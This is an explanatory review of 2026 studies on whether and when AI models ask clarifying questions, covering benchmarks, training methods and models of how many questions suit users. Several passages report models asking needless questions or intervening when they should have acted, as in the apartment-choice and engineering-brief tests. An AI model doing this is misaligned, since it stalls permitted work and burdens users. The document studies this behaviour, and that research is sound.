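The image experiment hardly tested whether a model can tell that a request is incomplete, because training made the assistant ask. With an ordinary request, nobody tells the model that something is missing. Two tests from November 2026 examine this situation. One removes known items from real requests and counts how often models ask. The other has models list the open decisions in a question about data, gives them answers, and checks which decisions they overlooked.

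### One request at three levels of vagueness

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, built the first test, VagueBench, from more than 100,000 requests to a commercial AI assistant. They kept the 4,930 that an assistant could answer well without asking anything. Language models then listed each request's *intents* (what the user wants done) and *details* (how they want it done). The average request has 1.36 intents and 4.63 details. A model rewrote each request at two levels of vagueness.

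| Version | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications | Nothing |
| Intent-vague | Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications | The task |
| Fully vague | Help me work on this article | The task, the format and the focus |

On average, an intent-vague request contains 77.0% of the original items. A fully vague one contains 18.7%, which leaves about five items to recover.

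The simulated user reveals a missing item only when a question matches it in meaning. In one example, the user types "Palo Alto Japanese food" but wants a restaurant near University Avenue for a business meal, at about $120 a person and preferably with a private room. If the model asks which area they would like to dine in, the simulated user gives the location. If a question matches none of the missing items, the simulated user gives a reply such as "you decide for me".

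The test has three measures. The *ask rate* is the share of requests to which the model first replies with a question. A full answer that ends with an optional follow-up question counts as an answer. The *recovery rate* is the number of missing items recovered per turn of questioning, and it includes only conversations in which the model asked. *Coverage* compares the final answer with the user's complete list of wishes:

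coverage = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of items in the answer that the user wanted, and R is the share of the user's wishes that the answer includes. Suppose a user has six wishes, and the answer includes three of them plus one item the user didn't want. Then P is 3/4, R is 3/6 and coverage is 0.60. If the model asked four questions and recovered three items, its recovery rate is 0.75.

### How often seven models asked

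The researchers tested seven models on 250 requests at each level of vagueness, without encouraging them to ask.

| Model | Ask rate, intent-vague | Ask rate, fully vague | Coverage, fully vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | 0.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 3.6% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.38 |
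| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.35 |

No model asked questions about more than 10.8% of the requests at either level. Larger models did not consistently ask more, so Zhang and colleagues blame training that rewards immediate answers and doubt that size alone will make models ask more often. This matters in practice because over half of the 5,000 real requests they analysed lacked critical information.

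Not asking is often reasonable for the intent-vague requests. Someone who wants five bullet points about an article's economic implications almost certainly wants a summary, so asking would waste their time. The fully vague requests are better evidence of whether models notice what is missing, because "Help me work on this article" could mean editing, translating or summarizing. Even GPT-5.4 asked about only one such request in nine.

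When the larger models did ask, their questions seem to have been good. Gemini recovered 0.80 missing items per turn on the fully vague requests, and GPT-5.4 recovered 0.65. But Gemini asked so rarely that its figure comes from only nine conversations.

How often models ask also depends on what kind of information is missing. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), five models asked for clarification on 33.7% of factual questions from which the researchers had removed what the question referred to. Individual models ranged from 31.7% to 35.9%. A missing subject is probably easier to notice than a missing budget, because a model can recommend a restaurant without knowing the budget. Guessing still made answers less accurate. In the 469 cases where a model answered both the full and the incomplete version of a question, it was right only on the full version in 97 and only on the incomplete version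 in 20.

### Judges who saw both versions

To check that the vague requests needed a question, Zhang and colleagues showed 100 of them to two graduate students. One student chose to ask a question for 98% of the intent-vague requests and the other for 96%, and both did so for all the fully vague ones. Qwen3.5-27B's rates were 1.6% and 2.0%. The researchers conclude from this gap that the problem is the model's behaviour, not the data.

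However, the students saw the complete request beside the vague one, so they could easily see that the word "summarize" was missing. Someone who saw only the vague version might have written the summary without asking. The students also judged no complete requests, so nobody knows how often they would have asked needlessly. Their answers confirm that the rewriting removed something, but they don't show how often people would ask, which is what a comparison with models needs. A fairer check would show people only the user's first message, with complete and vague requests mixed together.

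### Recognising a gap and asking about it

A model may fail to ask a question because it doesn't notice that information is missing, or because it notices and answers anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tried to separate these explanations by testing ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions from AmbigQA. Many questions in this collection have more than one correct answer. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014.

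When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given a question without being asked about ambiguity, they nearly always answered it. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on no more than about 5% of ambiguous questions. Models asked even less often when they were also given relevant Wikipedia passages.

Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect that a question is ambiguous without showing it. This may overstate the models' ability, because most of them also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous. A model that labels almost everything ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous questions even if it is poor at distinguishing them from clear ones.

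VagueBench has the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues added a line to Qwen3.5-27B's instructions allowing it to ask one question at a time if necessary. The ask rate on vague requests rose from about 2% to 38–47%. They take this as evidence of a suppressed ability, but the rate on complete requests rose just as much.

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Ask rate, complete | Ask rate, intent-vague | Ask rate, fully vague |
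|---|---|---|---|
| No encouragement | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Allowed to ask | 42.8% | 38.4% | 47.2% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 56.4% | 58.8% | 62.4% |
| Trained on the best conversations | 6.4% | 82.0% | 85.6% |
| DialogGRPO | 5.2% | 88.4% | 91.2% |

When the model was told it could ask questions, it did so slightly more often for complete requests than for requests with no stated task. The instruction made it ask more often but hardly better at telling when a question was needed. Uncertainty of Thoughts, a method that plans questions by information gain, had almost the same problem. Only the two trained versions clearly distinguished complete requests from vague ones.

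### What DialogGRPO training changed

DialogGRPO is the researchers' training method. It gives each question its own score, whereas the image experiment gave one score to a whole conversation. The scoring uses conversations prepared in advance:

1. At each point in a conversation, a stronger model that can see the missing items proposes several questions.
2. The simulated user answers each one, and the program records which items the answer reveals.
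3. The program merges conversations that have recovered the same items, whatever order they came in.
4. It scores each question, and training makes the model more likely to ask those that score above the average of the alternatives at that point.

The score for a useful question is roughly

score = α · min(new items, cap) + average of (final coverage − λ · number of questions)

The first part rewards what the question recovers immediately. The second part, the look-ahead, averages over ways the conversation could continue and subtracts λ for each question. A question that recovers nothing gets a below-average score. In tests, removing the look-ahead lowered coverage by 0.06 to 0.07, and removing the immediate reward led the model to recover fewer items per turn.

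After training, Qwen3.5-27B recovered 0.76 items per turn on intent-vague requests and 0.87 on fully vague ones, compared with 0.22 and 0.38 when it was only allowed to ask. A small Llama model trained with CollabLLM, an earlier method for training helpful conversation, asked about only 3.2% and 4.4% of these requests. After training with DialogGRPO, the same model asked about 76.6% and 82.0%.

The improvement in the final answers is harder to interpret. Coverage rose from 0.49 to 0.64 on intent-vague requests and from 0.38 to 0.67 on fully vague ones. But it also rose from 0.58 to 0.74 on complete requests, where there was nothing to recover and the model seldom asked. Training must also have changed how the model writes its answers, perhaps by keeping them closer to what the user said. This change could explain the whole gain on intent-vague requests, but the gain on fully vague ones is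 nearly twice as large, so the questions probably helped there.

The low ask rate on complete requests also needs some caution, because the trained model may partly have learned to recognise short or oddly worded requests. The same rewriting procedure produced the vague requests for training and testing, and a fully vague request is typically only five to ten tokens long.

AmbigQA is a better test because DialogGRPO training did not use it. On its ambiguous questions, Qwen's ask rate rose from 1.1% to 16.3%, and that of Gemma3-27B, trained the same way, rose from 1.1% to 34.4%. Without this training, GPT-5.4 had an ask rate of 5.1%. However, the scores that Zhang and colleagues report imply that only about 68% of the questions Qwen asked about, and 64% of Gemma's, were ambiguous. Choosing questions at random would have been right almost as often, since 57.5% of the questions in Su and Cardie's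 random sample from AmbigQA were ambiguous. The models' willingness to ask carried over to new material much better than their ability to tell when they needed to.

### Open decisions in a data query

VagueBench mostly measures whether a model asks at all, but a model can ask several sensible questions and still miss the one that decides the result. *Asking but Missing* (Hu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied this failure with questions that a model must turn into a program.

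The question "Which districts had the most withdrawals?" could refer to the number of withdrawals or the total amount withdrawn. Suppose customers in one district made 900 withdrawals averaging 50 euros, and customers in another made 300 averaging 200 euros. The first district leads by number, but the second leads by total amount, with 60,000 euros against 45,000. A model might ask how to treat ties and missing amounts, receive correct answers, and still rank the districts by number when the user meant the amount. The program would run without an error and show the user only the name of a district, so the output would not reveal the mistake.

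The test separates the asking from the programming:

1. The model receives the question, a description of the tables and any background information. It lists the decisions it considers open. For each one, it gives the assumption it would otherwise make, the alternatives and the reason the request doesn't settle the matter, and then writes a question.
2. The system answers the questions. Facts about the data come from the tables. Other answers come from a language model that can see a correct program, which the benchmark supplies, and describes its choices in plain language.
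3. The model writes its own program from the original request, its questions and the answers. The program is correct if its output matches that of the reference program.

The instructions for the first step include a checklist of five areas: which data to use, which records to include, how to calculate, what to return, and what to do in special cases such as missing values.

The researchers ran the test on BIRD-Pandas, a set of 1,534 questions about 11 databases, with twelve models.

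| Model | Correct without questions | Correct after answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.0% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.2% | 16.2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 18.3% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 10.6% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.1% | 41.6% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 46.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.4% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 37.9% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 62.8% | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.1% | 75.0% |
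| Qwen3.6-27B | 59.9% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.4% | 81.7% |

Every model improved by 3 to 28 percentage points, but even Gemini still got nearly one query in five wrong. In the four models that Hu and colleagues studied closely, asking questions corrected 210 to 351 programs per model but also broke 67 to 98 that had been correct without it.

Much of the improvement came from the checklist. In tests on three models, a free-form instruction to raise questions increased accuracy by 3 to 10 points over direct programming, and the checklist added another 10 to 18. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy was 37.9% with direct programming, 48.4% with the free-form instruction and 66.4% with the checklist. These models could ask many more of the useful questions when given the kinds of decision to look for. Anyone building a system for a single kind of task could write such a checklist, and it would cost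 far less than training.

### Relevant questions that miss the deciding one

For each of the four models, the researchers compared the questions it asked on queries that still failed with the decisions in the reference program. *Precision* is the share of a model's questions that address one of those decisions, and *recall* is the share of the decisions that the questions cover. Suppose a program depends on four decisions and the model asks three questions. If two of the questions each address a different decision and the third addresses none, precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/4.

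| Model | Precision | Recall | Remaining errors due to an unasked decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 81.6% | 82.4% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 84.4% | 76.5% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.7% | 71.0% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8% | 66.5% | 72.2% |

Most of the models' questions were relevant, but overall the models failed to ask about roughly a quarter of the decisions. These omissions were the largest source of remaining error for all four models, ahead of inadequate answers, ignored answers and coding mistakes. The precision and recall figures cover only failed queries, so recall over all queries may well be higher.

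Errors from decisions the model didn't ask about occurred in about 10% of all 1,534 queries for Qwen3-Max, 13% for Gemini, 14% for Qwen3.6-27B and 17% for DeepSeek. They make up a larger share of Gemini's errors (72.2%) than of any other model's because Gemini made far fewer errors from all other causes combined.

The counting rule also favours this explanation. A program can fail for several reasons, and the researchers assign each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, which is the asking step whenever a deciding question is missing. A language model classified the failures. Two people who checked 120 failures agreed with each other fairly well, and they attributed 57% to unasked decisions, compared with 60% for the model.

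### A reference program in place of the user

A more basic objection is that no user took part, so the reference program stands in for what a user would want. Some of its choices appear nowhere in the request, the table description or the background information. About a third of the decisions that the models did not ask about, and that led to these errors, were of this kind.

Given the question "Which school in Contra Costa has the highest number of test takers?", Qwen3.6-27B asked how to identify the county, how to resolve ties, which column holds the school's name and how to treat missing numbers. It then returned a blank because the table contains summary rows without a school name, and one of these had the highest number. The reference program skips such rows and finds Dougherty Valley High.

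This counts as an unasked question, but asking the user would have helped little. Someone who wants the name of a school may not know that the table has summary rows, and certainly doesn't want a blank. The model needed to check its own output and try again. Other choices may be arbitrary. For a question about which user has the fewest views, the reference program returns every user tied for last place and a model returned only the first, but many people would accept either answer.

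The withdrawals example is different because only the user knows whether they meant the number of withdrawals or the amount withdrawn. A decision can matter even when there is no clue about it, since clarifying questions are meant to uncover wishes that people forget to mention. But the test can't separate wishes that a user would have had from choices that only the programmer made.

By a rough calculation, unasked decisions would remain the largest source of error for three of the four models even if all the decisions without a clue were set aside. They would cause about 40% to 49% of the remaining errors for DeepSeek, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini, well ahead of any other source. For Qwen3-Max, their share would fall to about 26%, slightly below the 27.2% that came from inadequate answers.

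When the person or model answering the questions has seen the reference program, asking probably looks more useful than it would be with real users, because the answerer can respond even to questions on which a real user would have no opinion.

### Newer models with instructions to clarify

Neither test includes the strongest models of late 2026. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models in October on 100 software jobs based on real commissions from the freelance site Upwork. Each model receives an incomplete request with instructions to clarify it, and can ask a simulated client any number of questions before it starts programming. In a separate run, the model answers questions about what the client wants, and incomplete answers get half marks.

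GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on these questions, Claude Fable 5.1 84.3% and Claude Opus 5 84.0%. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored lowest, at 71.8%. Even the best model therefore chose to stop asking questions and start work before it fully understood the requirements. Misreading the client seems to explain only part of this, because the models gave wrong answers about only 2.8% to 6.4% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained.

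For two smaller models, the researchers also measured how much the missing information mattered.

| Share of jobs that passed every test | No contact with client | After asking | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62.3% of the gap between the first and last columns for Luna and 51.5% for GLM-5.3 Flash. These large gains suggest that recent models ask useful clarifying questions when told to. The test didn't measure whether they would have asked without the instruction, which VagueBench measured in the older models.

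### Needless and badly aimed questions

Telling a model to ask questions can also make it ask too many. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 ambiguous factual questions, database queries and requests for charts. A simulated user corrected the model's wrong assumptions and answered its relevant questions. The table shows results averaged across the three kinds of task.

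| Per conversation | No instruction | Told to ask when unclear | Tuned instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Repeated questions | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| Irrelevant questions (weighted) | 0.01 | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| Conversations with none of these | 29% | 24% | 39% |

The simple instruction halved the number of wrong assumptions but added about two bad questions to each conversation. The true number of bad questions is higher, because the researchers give irrelevant questions less weight when the user's meaning is still unclear. Final accuracy fell slightly on two of the three tasks and barely changed on the third. Without any instruction, Claude Opus 4.6, like GPT-5.4, made many wrong assumptions and asked hardly any needless questions.

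Dutta and colleagues describe how these questions go wrong. The model asks the user to confirm an interpretation that is already correct, or reopens a settled point in different words. It asks whether a chart should show a sum, an average or a count when the request already implies one, or asks about the chart type when the user has already chosen one. Sometimes it keeps asking for finer distinctions within a single point, for instance after learning that "why" refers to how something was possible and not to anyone's motives.

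For the tuned instruction, an AI coding tool reviewed 600 conversations and drew up rules against the recurring mistakes. The result was a compromise, with fewer wrong assumptions than before and few bad questions, but about six in ten conversations still contained at least one fault. The 600 conversations came from the same three datasets as the test, so the instruction may work less well on other datasets.

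A question can also be necessary but too general to help, so how often a model asks doesn't show whether its questions are useful. In an example from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, a user asked for an operating loss carryforward, a tax figure, from a table that covers 2018 and 2019. One model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave the wrong number. A model trained to ask informative questions asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019 and answered correctly.

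Newer models differ widely in how much they ask. Yang and Wang (2026), in *From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release*, tested two on 50 engineering briefs. Each brief describes a part, its supports and the forces on it. The model has to translate the brief into an exact specification, which a program uses to work out where to put the material. Forty briefs were fully stated, seven lacked something important and three described impossible problems that the model should refuse.

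| | GPT-6.1-Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Free to ask: right outcomes | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Free to ask: questions | 59 | 7 |
| Could ask only about its own assumptions: right outcomes | 47 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Could ask only about its own assumptions: questions | 6 | 5 |

GPT-6.1-Sol got 44 briefs right when it couldn't ask questions. When it could, it corrected the other six, but 45 of its 59 questions were about 26 of the fully stated briefs. Only one of the six corrections was on a fully stated brief, so those 45 questions led to at most one correction. Yang and Wang didn't check whether each brief already contained the answer, so some of the questions may have been reasonable. A program that had the intended specification answered the questions, and an engineer might have been less precise and less patient.

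Claude Opus 5.5 asked far fewer questions and made four errors. In two, it guessed a load missing from the brief, which a question could have settled. The other two were unit mix-ups, which asking about missing facts would not have prevented. With only 50 briefs, the difference in accuracy between the two models is not statistically significant.

The last two rows of the table come from an attempt to stop the needless questions. The models had to label each value as stated in the brief or assumed, and could ask only about the assumed ones. GPT-6.1-Sol then asked nothing about the fully stated briefs, but it got three more briefs wrong. Two of those three lacked something important, and the model asked no questions about either, although it had labelled the missing values as assumptions. Yang and Wang suggest requiring an answer for every assumption that would change the design. They haven't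 tested this, and it could bring back many of the needless questions, because in a related run the model also labelled assumptions in most of the specifications it got right.

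## How many questions are worth asking

GPT-6.1-Sol asked far more questions about the same engineering briefs than Claude Opus 5.5 did. The right number depends on how much trouble a question causes the user and how well the system could have guessed the answer. The value-of-information formula weighs these two factors for one user and one question at a time. *When to Ask a Question*, by Park, Donahue and Raghavan, uses a simple mathematical model to find how many questions suit a whole population and which users are worse off when a system asks too few.

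### Two groups with opposite tastes

Suppose a traveller wants an itinerary with ten open choices, such as the hotel and the restaurants, each with an expensive and a cheap option. One group of travellers starts out preferring the expensive option for every choice, and the other the cheap one. Each preference then flips with probability p, to allow for cases like a frugal traveller who wants one special dinner.

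The system knows p and the size of each group, but not which group a traveller belongs to. It asks about k of the n choices, follows those answers and guesses the rest. If B is the number of wrong guesses, the traveller's score is

U = n − k − B

Asking a question lowers the score by one point, the same as a wrong guess. Asking about the hotel can prevent at most one wrong guess about the hotel, so it is worthwhile only if the answer also improves the other nine guesses.

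With groups of equal size and p = 0.1, the calculation runs as follows:

1. With no questions, each guess is right half the time. Five of the ten are wrong on average, so the score is 10 − 0 − 5 = 5.
2. With one question, suppose the traveller chooses the expensive hotel. They now have a 90% chance of belonging to the expensive group. The chance that they also want the expensive restaurant is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Each of the nine remaining guesses is wrong with probability 0.18, which makes 1.62 mistakes, and the score is 10 − 1 − 1.62 = 7.38.
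3. With two questions, even a system that knew the traveller's group for certain would get a tenth of its eight guesses wrong. The score could be at most 10 − 2 − 0.8 = 7.2, and further questions lower this limit.

One question is therefore best. If p rises to 0.4, knowing the user's choice of hotel helps little in guessing the restaurant. The chance of a right guess after one answer is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so 4.32 of the nine guesses are wrong and the score is 4.68, which is lower than the 5 from asking nothing. With ten choices and equal groups, asking a question raises the score only if p is below one third.

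A question also becomes more useful when there are more choices, because then one answer improves more guesses. Park and colleagues find that with 30 choices, asking two questions can be best when one group is larger but not overwhelmingly so.

### What silence costs the minority

Now suppose 90% of travellers belong to the expensive group and p is 0.1 again. A system that asks nothing should choose the expensive option every time. The chance that a random traveller wants it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so on average 1.8 guesses are wrong and the score is 8.2. If the system asks one question, it has nine guesses left. On average, a tenth of them will be wrong even if it knows the group, so its average score can't exceed 10 − 1 − 0.9 = 8.1.

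The best policy on average is therefore to ask nothing. Travellers in the majority get one wrong guess and score 9, while those in the minority get nine wrong guesses and score 1.

A single question would nearly remove this difference in treatment. The answer identifies a traveller's group correctly 90% of the time, whichever group that is. If the system follows it for all the remaining choices, both groups average 7.38. Minority travellers gain 6.38 points and majority travellers lose 1.62, but the overall average falls because there are nine times as many majority travellers.

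| Policy with a 90% majority | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions, expensive itinerary | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |
| No questions, half expensive and half cheap | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One question, then follow the answer | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |

In the second row, a compromise itinerary also satisfies everyone equally, but much less than asking one question does. By the same arithmetic, asking one question gives the highest average satisfaction until the larger group makes up just under 80% of travellers. Beyond that point, a company that judges its system by average satisfaction has a reason to stop asking, even though the travellers who most need the question are still among its customers.

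### Giving more weight to bad results

Park and colleagues therefore replace the average with a measure that can penalise inequality:

W = 1/(1 − γ) × average of U^(1 − γ)

When γ is 0, this is the ordinary average. As γ grows, low scores count for more, and in the limit only the worst-off users matter.

A rough calculation assumes that every traveller gets exactly their group's average score. At γ = 2, the best policy is then the one with the lowest average of 1/U. Asking no questions gives 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 1/1 = 0.2. Asking one question gives 1/7.38, or about 0.14, so asking is now better. The full calculation uses each traveller's actual score, so it also counts majority travellers who gave an untypical answer to the one question and got an itinerary meant for the other group.

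A higher γ changes the output as well as the number of questions. At γ = 0 the system caters entirely to the group that seems more likely. At higher values it may hedge, for instance by putting both museums and cafés in an itinerary for someone whose answers fit both groups.

The best number of questions can rise and then fall as concern for the worst-off (γ) increases. With 25 choices, equal groups and p = 0.1, it is four at γ = 2, six at γ = 5 and two at γ = 10. The variety of the outputs, measured by entropy, follows the same pattern, going from 1.23 to 2.42 to 1.50, because a system with less information about its users has less basis for treating them differently.

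The rise occurs because more answers make the system less likely to mistake someone's group. The fall comes from people for whom every guess is wrong, who score n − k − (n − k) = 0 however many questions they answered. A system that asks nothing produces one itinerary, and only a traveller with the opposite taste on every choice scores zero. After one question there are two possible itineraries, and after k questions there can be up to 2ᵏ, each with its own exact opposite. When γ is very high, avoiding these zeros matters more than anything else, so the best policy is to ask nothing and choose a mixed itinerary whose exact opposite is rare.

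This argument depends on how many points each question deducts. If each deducts one point, asking about everything would treat all travellers equally but leave them all with zero points.

### The sushi rankings

Park and colleagues tested the idea on real preferences, using rankings of ten types of sushi by 5,000 people. They counted each person's top two types as liked and the other eight as disliked. A decision tree chose which types to ask about by information gain, and the program filled in the remaining preferences with the most likely values given the answers. Each question carried a penalty of 0.3 points instead of 1.

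| Aversion to inequality | Best number of questions |
|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 4 |
| γ = 5 | 9 |
| γ = 10 | 10 |

On the ordinary average, asking fewer than three questions brought no net benefit. The benefit peaked at four questions and then declined. With four questions, people with common tastes still did considerably better than others. Unlike in the theoretical example, the best number of questions didn't fall again, because someone who answers all ten still has 10 − 3 = 7 points.

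Asking ten questions can't be the fairest possible policy here, though. Everyone likes exactly two types, so a system that asked nothing and guessed that the user dislikes all ten would make two mistakes for each person. Everyone would score 8, which is better than 7 at any level of γ. The reported optimum seems to depend on the experiment's method of filling in missing tastes, which favors the most likely values even when γ is high. The score also has a weakness, since a list of ten dislikes doesn't help someone order sushi. The test does show that the best number of questions can depend heavily on how much a designer cares about unusual users, but its numbers shouldn't guide a real product.

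### Prices, populations and wrong answers

Whether asking helps in the 90% example also depends on how many points each question takes off. Suppose a question takes off 0.3 points, as in the sushi test, and the system asks two. It chooses the cheap itinerary only if both answers favour it, which happens with 81% of minority travellers and 1% of majority ones. Minority travellers then average 7.38 and majority travellers 8.54, so the overall average is 8.42, compared with 8.2 when the system asks nothing. Asking two questions gives a higher average than asking none whenever each question takes off less than about 0.41 points. Making questions easier to answer can therefore help unusual users without lowering the average.

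Real questions differ in how long they take to answer and how useful the answers are. In the cabinet-finding study, open questions took people more than three times as long to answer as yes-or-no ones. A laptop buyer's budget matters more than the colour of the case, but the model gives every preference the same weight, so it can't show the benefit of asking about the budget first.

The system also needs an accurate estimate of how common each taste is. If it estimates that 90% of travellers belong to the expensive group when the true figure is 70%, it will ask nothing and average 6.6 (0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1). Asking one question would have raised the average to 7.38. Park and colleagues acknowledge that language models may have incomplete or biased information about people's preferences. A system that asks nothing may also keep its wrong estimate for a long time, because it never collects the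 answers that would correct it.

In this model, asking a question still helps when some answers are wrong. In the example with equal groups and p = 0.1, one question raised the score by 2.38 points, and the gain is still about 1.7 if one answer in ten is wrong. But the model assumes that people have a preference to report, and the hiker who had never heard of lug depth had none. Guessing would take such a person effort and give the system almost no information.

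### Showing a draft and letting the user object

The model also assumes that the user cannot correct the result. Most people who get an unsuitable itinerary would say that it is too expensive. Suppose a system shows a draft without asking any questions, and the traveller can object to the whole draft, which lowers the score by one point. In the 90% example, majority travellers accept the draft and score 9. Minority travellers object, get a cheap itinerary with one mistake, and score 10 − 1 − 1 = 8. The average is 8.9, which is higher than the average from asking any number of questions, or from asking none and allowing no objection.

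An objection may well take more effort than an answer, because the user has to read an unsuitable draft, notice what is wrong and explain it. If each objection subtracts d points and the groups are equal in size, the average is 9 − d/2. That beats the 7.38 from one question as long as d is below about 3.2. The comparison slightly favours drafts, because the objection "too expensive" reveals the traveller's group directly, while the model allows questions only about individual choices. Its creators give two reasons for that limit: a group may have no obvious name, and people may not want to disclose their finances. If the system could ask whether the traveller wants an expensive or a cheap trip, everyone would average 8, and a draft would be better only if d were below 2.

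Drafting before asking any questions works best when few users will object to the draft, or when it is quick to read. Users with unusual tastes are left to make the corrections, and may have to repeat them with every new request. If objecting is too much trouble, they keep the bad draft.

The model leaves out another advantage of drafts, which is that people often recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, had 16 professionals write instructions for a long project, once for a human colleague and once for an AI system. The researchers propose that the AI show a rough draft in a form that depends on what is unclear. For a literature review, a list of themes would let the user check the scope, and one finished paragraph would let them check the depth and tone. The system could also add comments to the draft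 that mark where it was unsure and suggest alternatives, so that the user doesn't become attached to the first version.

Petridis and colleagues haven't built or tested this. Their participants also wanted the system to ask about unclear requests before starting work, so the interviews are less clear evidence for drafts over questions than the proposal might suggest.

Some people want to see an output before they specify anything. In *From Prompts to Worlds* (2026), a study of people creating 3D environments with AI, several participants began with broad or minimal descriptions to see how the system would respond. One tried basic elements such as windows and lighting before attempting a full scene. Questions from the system would have interfered with this experimentation.

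A system can also state its assumption alongside the draft. *CoWriter* (2026), which describes a system for writing documents with a language model, includes a prompt that tells the model to carry out direct requests such as "shorten" without asking. If a request is vague, the model should state its interpretation in one phrase, for instance that it is keeping a new section short, and invite the user to ask for more. The prompt leaves decisions about the document's direction, stance and contents to the user. This division seems sensible because a section that is too short is easy to extend, while a report that argues for the wrong conclusion may need a complete rewrite.

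*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses training to determine how often a small assistant asks questions and shows drafts. At each turn, the assistant can ask a question, show a draft or submit the last draft it showed. Before showing a draft, it predicts the user's reply and, if the predicted reply is a complaint, revises the draft up to three times. The reward combines the quality of the result with a very small penalty for the user's effort.

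| Task | Share of actions that were questions after training |
|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.0% |
| Programming | 2.9% |
| Writing a document | 32.7% |

The mathematics problems were complete as stated, so there was little to ask. The writing requests did not specify most of the document, and Zeng and colleagues think that asking directly uncovers what the user wants sooner than waiting for comments on a long draft. This suggests that a draft replaces questions best when the user can quickly say what is wrong with it.

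When the researchers added a reward for varied actions, the assistant kept asking questions in all three areas, but its scores fell. The lower scores are weaker evidence against asking than they seem, because the reward encouraged unpredictable choices in general rather than well-chosen questions. The mathematics scoring also gave drafts an advantage, since a conversation counted as solved if any message shown to the user contained the right answer. All the users were simulated, so no real person had to spend time reading bad drafts.

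Writing a draft first is harder to justify when the output takes hours to produce or can't be undone. The model may also rely too heavily on its first attempt, as Laban and colleagues observed. The program can avoid this by requesting the second version in a new prompt that includes the user's objection to the first.

### Missing preferences that change nothing

Before choosing between a question and a draft, a system can check whether the missing information matters. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict rule under which the system acts if at least one option is acceptable whatever the missing preference is, and asks otherwise.

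In one example, four people must choose one of four apartments. They want the apartment whose worst ranking from any of them is as good as possible.

| Resident | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | A4 | A3 | A1 | A2 |
| R2 | A4 | A2 | A1 | A3 |
| R3 | A1 | A3 | A2 | A4 |
| R4 | A2 | A4 | A1 | A3 |

Apartment A1 wins, because nobody ranks it below third and each of the others is somebody's last choice. If the system doesn't know whether R1 prefers A1 or A3, it doesn't need to ask, because A1 wins either way. But if it doesn't know whether R1 prefers A1 or A2, it should ask, because the answer determines which of those two wins.

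The group might also not have said how to combine its preferences. A4 has the best total ranking, although it is R3's last choice, whereas A1 is best for the worst-off resident. The system can ask whether to prioritize the average or the worst-off resident, a choice that γ expresses in the holiday model. If no apartment meets the limits on rent and commuting time, learning more about tastes won't help, and the system should propose the smallest change to a limit that makes a choice possible.

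This rule serves unusual users better than maximising the average does. In the 90% example, no single itinerary suits both groups, so the system would have to ask, even though not asking scores higher on average. It would still have to ask if the minority were one traveller in a thousand, which may be too cautious for a holiday but reasonable for a medical decision.

Li, Lin and colleagues tested models on 4,320 such problems, including apartment choices and meeting schedules. The right decision was to act in half of them, while the other half were the same kinds of problem but required a question or a changed limit. The table covers the three models whose errors they break down this way.

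| Model | Right decisions | Errors when it should have acted | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 303 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 244 | 123 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.3% | 468 | 83 |

GPT-6 Astra intervened needlessly in 14% of the problems where it should have acted, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 22%. VagueBench found the opposite fault, that models hardly ever asked. The difference probably comes from the instructions, since the problems given to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 said that asking was a possible response. Dutta and colleagues saw the same shift toward asking when they told GPT-5.4 to ask if anything was unclear.

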